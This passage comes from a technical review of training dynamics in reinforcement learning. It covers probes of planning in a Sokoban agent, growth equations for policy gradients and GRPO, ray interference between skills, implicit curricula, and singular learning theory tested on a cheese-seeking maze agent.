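Agents trained on a custom version of Pong went through a longer sequence of stages. They attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to their own paddle. The last shift came at about the same time as their results improved. In a version with a second ball that earned no reward, the agents kept giving that ball some attention, and in later tests they still sometimes chose to play it. This habit would not show in their reward curve if it rarely lost them a point.

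A network can also form plans that can't be seen in any single action. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent with no built-in model of the game. Its recurrent network runs three rounds of computation before each move.

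Bush and colleagues used probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that these events would never happen. Plotted across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the agent had to stand still for five timesteps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. In some puzzles, the agent first planned to push a box into the entrance of a corridor, then changed the plan once the route extended back from a second box at the far end.

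To check that the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues altered them. They built puzzles with a short and a long route, then added values to the network that, according to the probes, represented taking the long one. When they added these values to the final layer, the agent solved the puzzle by walking the long way in 98.8% of attempts and by pushing a box the long way in 80.6%. With random values of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of Sokoban networks, describes a consensus that networks of this type plan.

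The intervention matters because a successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information the probe detects. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that researchers need to consider carefully what such information allows them to conclude. McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes in their chess study could be detecting something that merely tends to occur alongside the concept.

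Bush and colleagues then studied how planning developed during training. They saved a checkpoint every million timesteps for the first 50 million, a fifth of the full training run. At each checkpoint, they measured how accurately the probes decoded the agent's plans. They also gave the agent extra thinking time by making it stand still for the first five timesteps, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty puzzles it solved as a result. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the agent benefited reliably from the pause only when the probes could decode its plans fairly well. An ordinary reward curve would not show this benefit, because it records how well the agent plays without the pause.

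The correlation is weaker evidence of a link than the interventions are. Two abilities that both improve during training tend to be correlated across checkpoints, even if neither depends on the other. Probe accuracy could also rise partly because the probes predict the agent's own later moves, and a more competent agent behaves more consistently. Repeating the interventions at early checkpoints would show more directly when the plans began to affect the agent's moves.

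A third internal measure concerns what the agent learns from. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, examined which pieces of recent experience made a PPO agent more likely to take a particular action. One agent drove on a simulated motorway, and the action was slowing down when it was close behind another car. For each record of experience *i*, they calculated

*I*ᵢ = Σ ⟨∇ log π(*a*|*s*), ∇*L*ᵢ⟩

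The first term is the direction in which changing the weights most increases the log probability of action *a* in situation *s*. The second is the direction in which record *i* pushes the weights during training. A record has a positive influence if the two directions broadly agree. The sum covers the updates that use the record within one round of training.

The most influential records changed character in three stages:

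1. At first, they were cases in which slowing down had turned out better than expected, or another action had turned out worse, with little regard to the traffic situation.
2. Later, the most influential records came from situations like the target one, in which the agent was also close behind another car.
3. Near the end of learning, most records had almost no influence, and the remaining differences were largely noise.

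Hu, Wu and colleagues measured the change with a quantity they call roughness:

roughness = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ(*I*ᵢ − *I*ⱼ)² / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ

They first rescaled the influences so that the largest had a size of 1. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is large when two records come from similar situations. For two such records, influences of 0.9 and 0.8 have a squared difference of 0.01, while influences of 0.9 and −0.8 have a squared difference of 2.89. Roughness was high in the first stage, fell markedly in the second and stayed low in the third.

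The probability of slowing down rose steadily throughout these stages, so the source of learning can change while the behaviour itself improves smoothly. But the researchers deliberately chose behaviours whose probability kept rising, so this case does not show how often this happens. Their method also measures the influence of experience only within a single round of training, so it misses the effect that an early experience has by changing what the agent encounters later.

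### Do internal changes come first?

The cases do not follow a single order:

| Agent | Internal change | Change in behaviour or score | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | More attention to the ball and paddle | Higher game score | Internal change first |
| Pong | More attention to the agent's own paddle | Better results | About the same time |
| Football | Estimates favour a ball moving towards the teammate | Teammates stop crowding the ball | Probably internal change first |
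| Chess | Piece values, followed by many other concepts | Standard openings | Piece values first, then overlapping |
| Sokoban | Probes can read the agent's plans | Extra thinking time helps | Closely linked, order unclear |
| Motorway driving | Influential experience comes from similar situations | Slowing down becomes more likely | Behaviour changes throughout |

The football result comes from the players' estimates of their chances of scoring. For about the first ten hours of training, these estimates tended to be lower when the ball travelled towards the teammate, and later they were higher. Division of labour did not begin to recover until about 24 hours. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early estimates may have made sense when both players were crowding the ball, since sending it away from the teammate could have kept them from getting in each other's way.

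The training steps reported for the chess network are too far apart to show the order of changes that happened close together. Many of them double each time, from 16,000 to 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000. If the probes began to improve between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, that could have been before or after the network adopted standard openings at around 25,000. Both sets of measurements also come from the same network, and a single update can improve its choice of moves and change its internal values.

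Breakout seems to offer the clearest case of an internal change coming first, because attention shifted before the game score improved. But attention measures what affects the network's output, so the agents' choices of action may already have been changing when it shifted. The score could miss such a change, since an agent that moves its paddle closer to the ball but still misses scores no extra points. Measuring the average distance between the paddle and the ball at each checkpoint would show whether behaviour had also changed before the score improved.

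## Why do agents often learn one skill at a time?

Opponents explain some of the stages in hide-and-seek, but agents can also learn in stages when nothing around them changes. An agent learns only from what it does, so a skill it rarely attempts improves slowly. Its skills also share one set of weights, so an update that improves one skill can make another worse. Together, these effects can produce long plateaus followed by fast changes, even when the later skill is no more complex than the earlier one.

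### Rare actions improve slowly

Suppose an agent has two actions, one of which earns a reward of 1 and the other nothing. A softmax policy turns a preference score θ into the probability of choosing the right action:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The average reward is then also *p*. A policy gradient method, the family that includes PPO, raises θ at a rate equal to the slope of the average reward, which is *p*(1 − *p*). This slope is small when *p* is small, because the agent seldom tries the right action and so seldom gets a reward to learn from. The same slope determines how much a change in θ changes *p*. Multiplying the two gives the growth rate:

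d*p*/d*t* = *p*²(1 − *p*)²

The probability grows about 640 times as fast at *p* = 50% as at *p* = 1%. The table shows how long each part of the growth takes, both here and in supervised training, which gives the agent the right answer every time. The growth rate in supervised training is *p*(1 − *p*)². The time units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Growth in success | Learning from its own actions | Learning from given answers |
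|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 2.3 |
| 1% to 2% | 51 | 0.7 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 2.5 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 | 13 |

An agent learning from its own actions takes almost twice as long to raise *p*, the probability of taking the action, from 1% to 2% as from 10% to 90%. A plot of *p* therefore stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, even though the equation contains no threshold or sudden event. If this action is the agent's only source of reward, the reward curve has the same shape, but the rise is easy to miss if the action is one small source among many.

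These figures describe the average update, but a real agent learns from a limited number of attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts include no success. Luck therefore affects when the fast growth begins, so it can begin at different times in different seeds.

With more than two actions, a good action can hide a better one. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Each update changes an action's score by

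η × π(*a*) × (*r*(*a*) − average reward)

where η is the learning rate, π(*a*) the action's probability and *r*(*a*) its reward. An agent that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% gets close to the best policy within about 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the agent moves towards the second-best action, and the best one becomes rarer. It then takes more than 7,000 updates to escape, although the average reward is already close to 0.9. A reward curve would show a fast rise and then a small, late gain of about 0.1, even though the agent had switched almost entirely from one action to another.

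This example uses exact updates, so sampling noise does not cause the delay. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves that even exact updates can take an extremely long time on tasks with many states. The proof uses a worst-case task built to be difficult, so it does not predict how long a typical task takes.

An agent's initial learning speed also depends on how often it receives a useful reward. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that outputs a number and tries to hit a target. With dense reward, every miss is penalised by its squared distance from the target, so even a bad attempt gives the agent some information about which way to adjust. With sparse reward, only attempts near the target earn a noticeable reward.

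Suppose the agent has to get within 0.1 target widths of the right value, where the width includes its own random exploration. According to formulas from Vastola and colleagues, starting 4 widths away instead of 2 makes learning take about 46 times as long with sparse reward, but only 1.2 times as long with dense reward. If effort is also penalised, the agent may settle on doing almost nothing, which the researchers call quitting. This happens because the penalty pushes the agent towards zero everywhere, while the target's pull is very weak from a distance.

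In one sparse-reward task, an agent can learn faster when it has more to learn. If the right answer depends on several inputs, the agent's weights for those inputs at first move away from their correct values. This makes its misses more varied, so some land near the target, and the agent learns much faster than one with only a single value to adjust. A researcher tracking the weights would therefore see them get worse during a useful stage of learning.

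### The growth equation for language models

Language models often train on problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar growth equation for this setting. They studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the probability *p* of a right answer grows as

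d*p*/d*t* = η × (*Y*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. *Y* measures the quality of the checker that awards them. It is the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. (Rad and colleagues write the equation for the probability of a wrong answer, which reverses the sign.)

With a perfect checker, *Y* is 1 and σ is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the growth rate becomes η[*p*(1 − *p*)]^(3/2), which is highest at 50%. Going from 1% to 2% takes about 6 time units, and going from 10% to 90% takes about 11. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight, which shortens the slow start without removing it. A model with a starting success rate of exactly zero never improves, because it has no successes to reinforce.

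An unreliable checker slows learning, and Rad and colleagues estimate that halving *Y* roughly doubles the number of steps. Their equation also implies that the slowdown is greater when right answers are rare. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so *Y* is 0.7. Growth is nearly six times slower than with a perfect checker at *p* = 1%, but only 1.4 times slower at 50%. This is because false positives keep σ large even when right answers are rare, so the rare successes no longer get extra weight. Such a checker therefore lengthens the wait before the rise much more than the rise itself, which makes the improvement look more sudden by comparison.

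Rad and colleagues tested the effect of *Y* by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python programming problems and flipping some of the rewards. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

| *Y* | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
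| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results support the prediction that the sign of *Y* determines whether the model improves or gets worse. They do not show whether a single problem follows the predicted growth curve, because each figure averages over 594 problems. The equation also assumes that practice on one problem has no effect on the others.

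### Two skills that share a parameter

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied what happens when practice on one skill does affect another. In their smallest example, an agent faces one of two situations, called contexts, and chooses between two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in context 1, action 2 earns 1 in context 2, and the other combinations earn nothing. The agent therefore has two skills, one for each context. Their success probabilities are

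*J*₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ + θ₃)))

*J*₂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₂ − θ₃)))

The parameter θ₁ matters only in context 1 and θ₂ only in context 2. The shared parameter θ₃ is a general preference for action 1, so raising it helps skill 1 and harms skill 2.

To measure the conflict, Schaul and colleagues compare the two gradients, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to improve each skill fastest. Writing *a* for *J*₁(1 − *J*₁) and *b* for *J*₂(1 − *J*₂), the gradients are *a* × (1, 0, 1) and *b* × (0, 1, −1). Interference is the cosine of the angle between them:

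ρ = ⟨∇*J*₁, ∇*J*₂⟩ / (‖∇*J*₁‖ ‖∇*J*₂‖) = −*ab* / (√2*a* × √2*b*) = −1/2

The cosine here is always −1/2, so the skills conflict throughout training. A positive cosine would mean that practising one skill helps the other, and zero would mean no effect.

Training follows the sum of the two gradients. Each skill's growth rate is its own gradient multiplied by that sum:

d*J*₁/d*t* = 2*a*² − *ab*

d*J*₂/d*t* = 2*b*² − *ab*

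The squared term is the skill's gain from its own practice, and −*ab* is its loss from practice on the other skill. If the agent succeeds 50% of the time in context 1 and 10% in context 2, then *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.09. Skill 1 grows at 0.125 − 0.0225 = 0.1025, and skill 2 changes at 0.0162 − 0.0225 = −0.0063. Total reward rises at 0.0962 while skill 2 gets worse.

A curve of total reward cannot fall during such a loss, because the two rates add up to *a*² + *b*² + (*a* − *b*)², which cannot be negative. Separate curves for the two contexts would show the loss immediately.

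Schaul and colleagues call a state "winner-take-all" if one skill improves while the other stalls or declines. Skill 2 stalls or declines whenever *b* is at most half of *a*. When both skills are near zero, this means skill 1 succeeds at least twice as often as skill 2. If two weak skills are equally likely to start at any angle from the origin on a plot of *J*₁ against *J*₂, the chance of starting in a winner-take-all state is about 59%.

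### From a small lead to a long plateau

A small early lead in one skill can delay the other for a very long time. Suppose skill 1 starts at 5% and skill 2 at 1%. In a numerical solution of the two equations, skill 1 reaches 90% after about 20 time units, while skill 2 drops to 0.09%. Skill 2 keeps falling to about 0.005%, and the agent needs more than 20,000 time units to learn it. Without context 1, skill 2 would have grown from 1% to 90% in about 61 time units.

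The agent gets stuck near a saddle point, where *J*₁ is 1 and *J*₂ is 0. Learning stops completely at that point because skill 1 has nothing left to gain and skill 2 is never rewarded. Near it, the policy changes very slowly until it moves away. When the two skills are at 99% and 1%, total reward grows at 0.0002 per time unit, compared with 0.125 when both are at 50%. The reward curve therefore plateaus at half the maximum before rising again.

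Removing either the interference or the agent's dependence on its own actions changes the outcome. The table gives the growth rates at the same starting point, with skill 1 at 50% and skill 2 at 10%.

| Training setup | Skill 1 | Skill 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameter, agent's own actions | +0.1025 | −0.0063 |
| No shared parameter, agent's own actions | +0.0625 | +0.0081 |
| Shared parameter, right answers given | +0.025 | +0.117 |

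Without the shared parameter, skill 2 still starts slowly, but learning skill 1 no longer makes it worse. When the agent receives the right answers, the gradients conflict just as much, but the weaker skill improves faster because it has more errors to correct. Schaul and colleagues proved that total progress in this setup never speeds up again after slowing down, so learning has no plateaus. Training on randomly chosen actions also removed the effect in their experiments, because the agent keeps practising the weaker skill.

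About half of the runs that began with a combined success of 0.2 hit a plateau flat enough to make learning at least ten times slower than necessary. Runs in which the two skills started nearly equal usually avoided a plateau. The plateau's length also depends heavily on a run's starting point. In the example above, halving skill 2's initial success rate makes the plateau more than four times as long. Runs with different seeds can therefore leave their plateaus at very different times, and Schaul and colleagues warn that plateaus tend to disappear when researchers average many runs.

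Schaul and colleagues also tried larger versions with up to eight contexts and eight actions. With eight of each, the agent typically learned about three skills before the first plateau and then most of the others one at a time. Each plateau lasted much longer than the one before, so the curves looked like staircases even on a logarithmic time axis. They suggest two reasons why the plateaus get longer. The agent gets worse at the last skills throughout the earlier stages, so it starts learning them from a very low level. It also has to learn them without undoing the others, which leaves fewer useful directions for its parameters to move in.

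### Does interference stall real agents?

The bandit leaves out much of ordinary reinforcement learning. Its rewards are certain, its contexts appear equally often, and an action never affects what the agent sees next. Its skills also always conflict, whereas skills in a large network can help each other. Schaul and colleagues point out that many complex tasks produce no visible plateaus. Nor does a plateau prove ray interference, because some simple networks also plateau in supervised training.

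Atari games provide a more realistic test. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, trained a version of Rainbow on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and few rewards. The agent's score levelled off at about 6,600. They then made a copy and trained it separately, starting every episode where the original had got stuck. This meant that what the copy learned about later rooms could not damage the original's play in earlier ones. The copy got past the obstacle and raised the highest score to 14,500.

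Fedus and colleagues repeated the experiment across the Atari collection with a standard Rainbow agent. The copy improved the score in 75% of games, and the median improvement was 25%. Training the original for twice as long gave a median improvement of only 3.3%, and doubling the network's capacity gave 7.4%. However, the copy also got far more practice in the later parts of each game, so its separate weights may not explain the whole gain.

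They tested interference more directly by training an agent on one part of a game and measuring how its prediction errors changed in other parts. In Pong, the errors generally fell everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five parts increased the errors in all the others. The agents learned from stored experience as well as recent play, so what they learned from depended less on their current skill. The results are good evidence that skills within one game can conflict, but they do not test the full combination that Schaul and colleagues describe.

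### When easier tasks help with harder ones

Easy and hard tasks often depend on the same skill, so practice on the easy ones helps with the hard ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* analyses this case for a small language model that must apply a list of operations in the right order. The model already knows how to carry out each operation but must learn to find the next one in the list. It earns a reward only if the final result is correct. Problems with more steps are harder, and training mixes problems of several lengths at random.

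Let Δ be roughly the probability of getting one step right. Apart from lucky guesses, the model solves an *L*-step problem with probability Δ^*L*, and such problems push it to improve with a strength proportional to

Δ^*L* × (1 − Δ)

The first factor is tiny while the model still makes frequent mistakes, and the second shrinks as fewer mistakes remain to correct. The table shows the strength for three lengths, assuming for simplicity that Δ is the same for all three.

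| Δ | 5 steps | 45 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.0009 | Almost 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |

At first, the model learns mainly from short problems. By the time it has little left to learn from them, it can solve medium-length problems often enough to learn from those, which in turn prepares it for longer ones. The paper calls this progression an implicit curriculum, because nobody schedules it. If training contains only 5-step and 500-step problems, the short ones alone have to raise Δ almost to 1 while their effect fades. Success on the long problems meanwhile stays near zero, then rises quickly. The full theory predicts an even larger difference, because a longer list also makes it harder to find the right operation.

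The mathematical result is that the waits between levels are much shorter when each problem length is at most a fixed multiple of the one before than when the ratio is very large. The waits may not disappear, so progress is only relatively steady. In a small experiment, training on a mixture of 5-, 15- and 45-step problems led to success at each length in turn. With only 5- and 35-step problems, the success rate on the longer ones stayed near zero throughout training, even though 35 steps is shorter than 45.

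The same researchers trained larger language models to multiply numbers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that trained only on 5-digit multiplication got no answers right in 1,000 training steps. They also compared training on every length from 3 to 9 digits with training on only 3, 6 and 9, and trained a model with 4 billion parameters on either 4, 6 and 10 digits or 4, 10 and 18. When the gaps between lengths were small, accuracy on each length improved soon after accuracy on the one before. When the gaps were large, the next length took much longer to improve, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

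The comparison for the smaller model is more convincing because nine digits was the hardest length in both mixtures. The larger model's second mixture had wider gaps but also much harder problems, so either could explain why the model failed. Averaging accuracy over all lengths could hide the staircase, but the experiment's separate accuracy curves show it.

The theory covers only problems that differ in length, and its researchers acknowledge that real problems can be hard in other ways. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit from easy problems when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model had failed each of their hard problems in all 128 attempts. In their version of GRPO, a group of answers that are all wrong produces no update, because every reward equals the average. Adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones sped up progress on the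 hard set at first, but performance then levelled off below what the model achieved when trained on the hard problems alone.

Qu and colleagues also trained a model on just one easy and one hard problem. When the two were unrelated, the model learned the easy one quickly but took much longer to learn the hard one than when trained on the hard one alone. They attribute this delay to ray interference. They report inconsistent results for a related easy problem, which slightly sped up learning of the hard one according to the text but slowed it down according to a figure caption. Giving the model the opening lines of a human solution to the hard problem worked better, because the model then succeeded often enough to learn. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also reports that training on some problems can harm performance on others, and that learning concentrates on problems the model already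 solves often.

These findings are compatible with the implicit curriculum if easy problems help only when they use a skill that the hard ones need. In the multiplication experiments, multiplying a longer number includes the steps for multiplying a short one. Two unrelated mathematics problems may have little in common beyond being solved with the same network weights.

### Could this explain the foraging agents?

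The foraging agents meet one of the conditions for ray interference, because PPO trains them on their own recent behaviour. An agent that waits near its starting point gets little practice at finding distant food or returning to it. If waiting also earns a decent reward, updates that reinforce waiting could make travelling even rarer. The agent would then get better at travelling slowly for a long time, and improve quickly once travelling worked often enough to be reinforced.

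Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their reward curves give it only limited support. If two skills conflict strongly, each agent's reward should plateau clearly before the change, but the foraging transitions were only partly visible. Averaging over five seeds could have hidden the plateaus, or travel could consist of many smaller skills that improved at different times.

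A researcher could distinguish lack of practice from interference by starting from a checkpoint at around iteration 15,000. Placing the agent near distant food in some training episodes would give it more practice at finding its way between patches. If long-range travel then appeared much earlier than iteration 20,000, lack of practice had probably delayed it. To test for interference, the researcher could calculate the cosine between the gradient from experience near the starting point and the gradient from experience far away. A clearly negative cosine across seeds would mean that learning to wait was making the agents worse at travelling.

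## Do agents move from simple strategies to complex ones?

Lack of practice and interference can explain why an agent learns one skill before another, but they don't imply that the earlier strategy is simpler. Elliott and colleagues argue that it should usually be simpler. Their theory, which they revised in November 2026, extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for statistical models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings can give the same result.

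### A learner that considers every policy

The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner. An ordinary agent has one policy at a time, but this learner divides its confidence among all possible settings of the network's weights. The division before any experience is called the prior, and the division updated by experience is called the posterior.

Each setting's share depends on its regret *G*, the best achievable expected return minus its own. After *n* episodes, the learner has multiplied the setting's initial share by about e^(−*nG*), then rescaled all shares to sum to 1. After 100 episodes, the share of a policy with a regret of 0.1 has therefore shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 relative to that of a policy with zero regret. The learner has to estimate regret from the episodes it has seen. Episodes generated by a different policy get more weight in the estimate if the policy being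 evaluated would have been more likely to produce them.

A strategy's total share also depends on how many settings of the weights produce it. The local learning coefficient λ measures this near a particular setting. Suppose a researcher makes small random changes to the weights. The proportion of changes that keep the regret within a small amount ε of its original value falls roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks. Halving ε halves this proportion if λ is 1, but divides it by about a billion if λ is 30. Elliott and colleagues treat λ as a measure of complexity because a policy with a high λ works only if many aspects of the weights are set precisely.

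In the simplest cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which moving the weights increases the error. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, give an example from supervised learning, a tiny network that compresses six features into two dimensions. The network can represent five of the features as the corners of a pentagon or all six as the corners of a hexagon. The hexagon fixes three more parameters, so λ rises from 7 to 8.5.

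The two quantities combine into a simple formula. After *n* episodes, a setting has lost little confidence relative to the best one nearby if its extra regret is below about 1/*n*. The proportion of nearby settings that meet this condition is about *n*^(−λ), so the region's total share is roughly e^(−*nG*) × *n*^(−λ). The free energy is the negative logarithm of this share:

free energy ≈ *nG* + λ log *n*

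Here, log is the natural logarithm. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most confidence. Doubling *n* doubles the regret term but adds only 0.69λ to the complexity term. A simple policy with higher regret can therefore have the lower free energy when data are scarce, but as data accumulate, a complex policy with lower regret eventually has the lower free energy.

### When the better policy takes over

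Let δλ be the complex policy's extra complexity and δ*G* the simple policy's extra regret. The two free energies are equal at a number of episodes *n*\* that satisfies

*n*\* / log *n*\* = δλ / δ*G*

For example, suppose δλ is 96 (roughly the average difference between the first two stages in the experiment described below) and δ*G* is 0.1. The right-hand side is then 960, so the switch happens near *n* = 8,700.

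| Episodes | Cost of the simple policy's extra regret | Cost of the complex policy's extra complexity | Policy with the larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 663 | Simple |
| 5,000 | 500 | 818 | Simple |
| 8,700 | 870 | 871 | About equal |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 951 | Complex |

The costs change gradually, but the shares change abruptly because they depend exponentially on the costs. About 100 episodes after the two policies have equal shares, the complex one's share is over 7,000 times the simple one's, although *n* has grown by only about 1%.

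The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, which can delay or remove a switch. The proof also assumes that an optimal policy almost always achieves the best possible return, as it does in a deterministic environment. ForageWorld, with its roaming cows and predators, probably does not meet this condition. For policies that are only locally optimal, such as those in the early stages, the formula requires a further condition on how much the regret estimates vary.

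### From the corner to the cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory's prediction on the mouse that looks for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In their main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the other 60%, a share they call α. The mouse had 64 steps to reach the cheese and earned a reward of 1 for doing so, discounted by a factor of 0.98 for each step after the first.

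They trained a network with about 200,000 weights using REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy gradient methods. Each update used 9,600 episodes, and a full run had 8,138 updates. The agents began by moving at random, and most then went through three stages:

| Stage | What the mouse does | Regret | Average complexity estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up or left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 0.51 | 30 | About 6 |
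| Corner | Takes a shortest route to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 0.37 | 126 | About 46 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 0 | 328 | About 85 |

The regrets in the table follow from the rules of the game, assuming the mouse carries out each strategy perfectly. A mouse in the up-or-left stage eventually reaches the corner but wastes moves bumping into walls. From a cell five rows below the corner and five columns to its right, it takes about 12.5 steps on average instead of 10. A corner-seeking mouse avoids this waste but finds the cheese in only about 58% of episodes, because it never moves down or right.

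To detect the stages automatically, Elliott and colleagues treated a policy as a list of probabilities, one for each of the four moves in each of the 14,520 states. They measured the straight-line distance between this list and the nearest policy that fits a given strategy, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, and set the cutoff at 0.15. An agent that moves up and left 45% of the time each, and down and right 5% each, is at 0.08 from the up-or-left strategy, so it counts as using that strategy. If the probabilities are 40% and 10% instead, the distance is 0.16, slightly above the cutoff.

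The cutoff affects the estimated start of some stages more than others. With cutoffs between 0.12 and 0.16, the median time between entering the up-or-left stage and entering the corner stage varied by at most 10%. A cutoff of 0.085 made it up to 43% longer. Above 0.16, the method detected the corner stage too early, and below 0.05 it detected no stages at all. The method finds only strategies that the researchers have already described. In a few runs, the mouse learned to behave optimally only on one side of the cheese, and the researchers had to define an extra stage for this.

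### Measuring complexity

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a network of this size, so Elliott and colleagues estimated it by disturbing the weights. Starting from a checkpoint, they repeatedly added small random changes while pulling the weights towards lower regret and back towards their starting values. The estimate is 1,000 times the average increase in regret, so estimates of 30 and 328 mean that regret rose by an average of 0.03 and 0.328 respectively.

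The averages come from 25 runs, with four checkpoints from within each stage. The estimate rose quickly at each transition as regret fell. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases" and had already found it in their small network. The overall size of the weights rose steadily throughout training, without such steps.

The complexity estimate seems to reflect more than regret, although a good policy's estimate could be higher partly because it has more return to lose when its weights are disturbed. Between the up-or-left stage and the cheese stage, average return rises about 2.5-fold, from 0.35 to 0.86, while the complexity estimate rises about 11-fold. Elliott and colleagues also rejected the hypothesis that complexity is a linear function of regret across the three stages (p = 0.0001). The absolute values are less certain, because the sampling method has a bias of unknown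 size and depends on settings such as the strength of the pull towards the starting point.

### How regular are the stages?

The transitions happened at fairly predictable times. Elliott and colleagues trained about 25 agents with each of 12 combinations of α and the discount factor γ. The agents entered the up-or-left stage early in every combination. The number of updates before they moved on to the corner stage closely followed

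−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

The formula accounted for 99.3% of the variation, and its largest relative error was 9.1%. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, it predicts a transition after about 990 updates, where a 9.1% error would be about 90 updates. Reducing γ to 0.97, which penalises slow routes more, moves the transition earlier, to about 740 updates.

These dates are much later than a literal use of the free energy formula would suggest. By update 990, the agent has trained on about 9.5 million episodes, more than 1,000 times the 8,700 in the illustration, which is fewer than a single update uses. The effect of α is also the opposite of what the free energy formula implies. When the cheese is more often away from the corner, the corner strategy has a larger advantage over moving up or left at random, so the agent should switch sooner unless the complexity gap also grows. But in the fitted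 formula, raising α by 0.1 delays the switch by about 69 updates.

Some agents skipped the corner stage. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, agents always went straight from moving up or left to seeking the cheese. With γ at 0.98 and α at 0.7, only some did. At the extremes, an agent that only sees cheese in the corner never learns to seek it elsewhere. If the agent finds cheese equally often in every cell, it has no reason to favour the corner.

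The theory allows agents to skip a stage. Dividing a policy's free energy by log *n* gives λ + *G* × (*n*/log *n*), a straight line when plotted against *n*/log *n*. The corner policy has the lowest line at some point only if moving to it adds less complexity per unit of regret removed than moving from it to the cheese policy does. This condition is harder to meet as α rises, because the corner policy misses the cheese more often, which fits the skipping at high α.

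The main runs conflict with the same condition. By the values in the table of stages, moving from the up-or-left policy to the corner policy adds about 690 units of complexity per unit reduction in regret, while moving from the corner policy to the cheese policy adds only about 540. The idealised learner should therefore skip the corner stage, but 23 of the 25 agents went through all three stages. Elliott and colleagues compared the same two ratios when testing for a straight-line relationship and also found that the first was significantly higher, but they do not discuss what this implies for the order of stages.

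Errors in the complexity estimates could explain the mismatch only if they affect some stages more than others, since multiplying all three estimates by the same factor would not change the comparison. Alternatively, the agents may pass through the corner strategy because it is easy to reach by small changes to the weights. Either way, the experiment supports the prediction that complexity rises as regret falls more strongly than it supports the formula's predictions of when agents change strategy.

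### Transitions that show in regret

These transitions are obvious in the performance curve, unlike the foraging agents' shift, because Elliott and colleagues calculated regret exactly and plotted single runs. The theory also predicts that regret falls at a transition. It may explain why stages exist, but not why a reward curve would hide them.

But a different choice of test episodes can hide one of the transitions. If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that seeks the corner and one that seeks the cheese both have zero regret. Elliott and colleagues repeated their complexity estimates using only such episodes. The estimate often spiked or changed direction when the agent switched from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese, even though regret on those episodes could not reveal the switch. These estimates were much noisier than the originals, both within runs and between seeds.

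In the later parts of the corner and cheese stages, the complexity estimate gradually fell while the policy and its regret stayed nearly the same. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. Tracking such changes is slow, since each estimate took about five hours on a graphics processor, compared with about three hours for an entire training run.

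It is unclear whether the foraging agents moved from a simple strategy to a complex one when they switched from fishing near the start to travelling between patches, because nobody has estimated the local learning coefficient for those agents. Travelling between patches looks more complex to an observer, but it may not be more complex for a network to represent.

### Does ordinary training follow the Bayesian learner?

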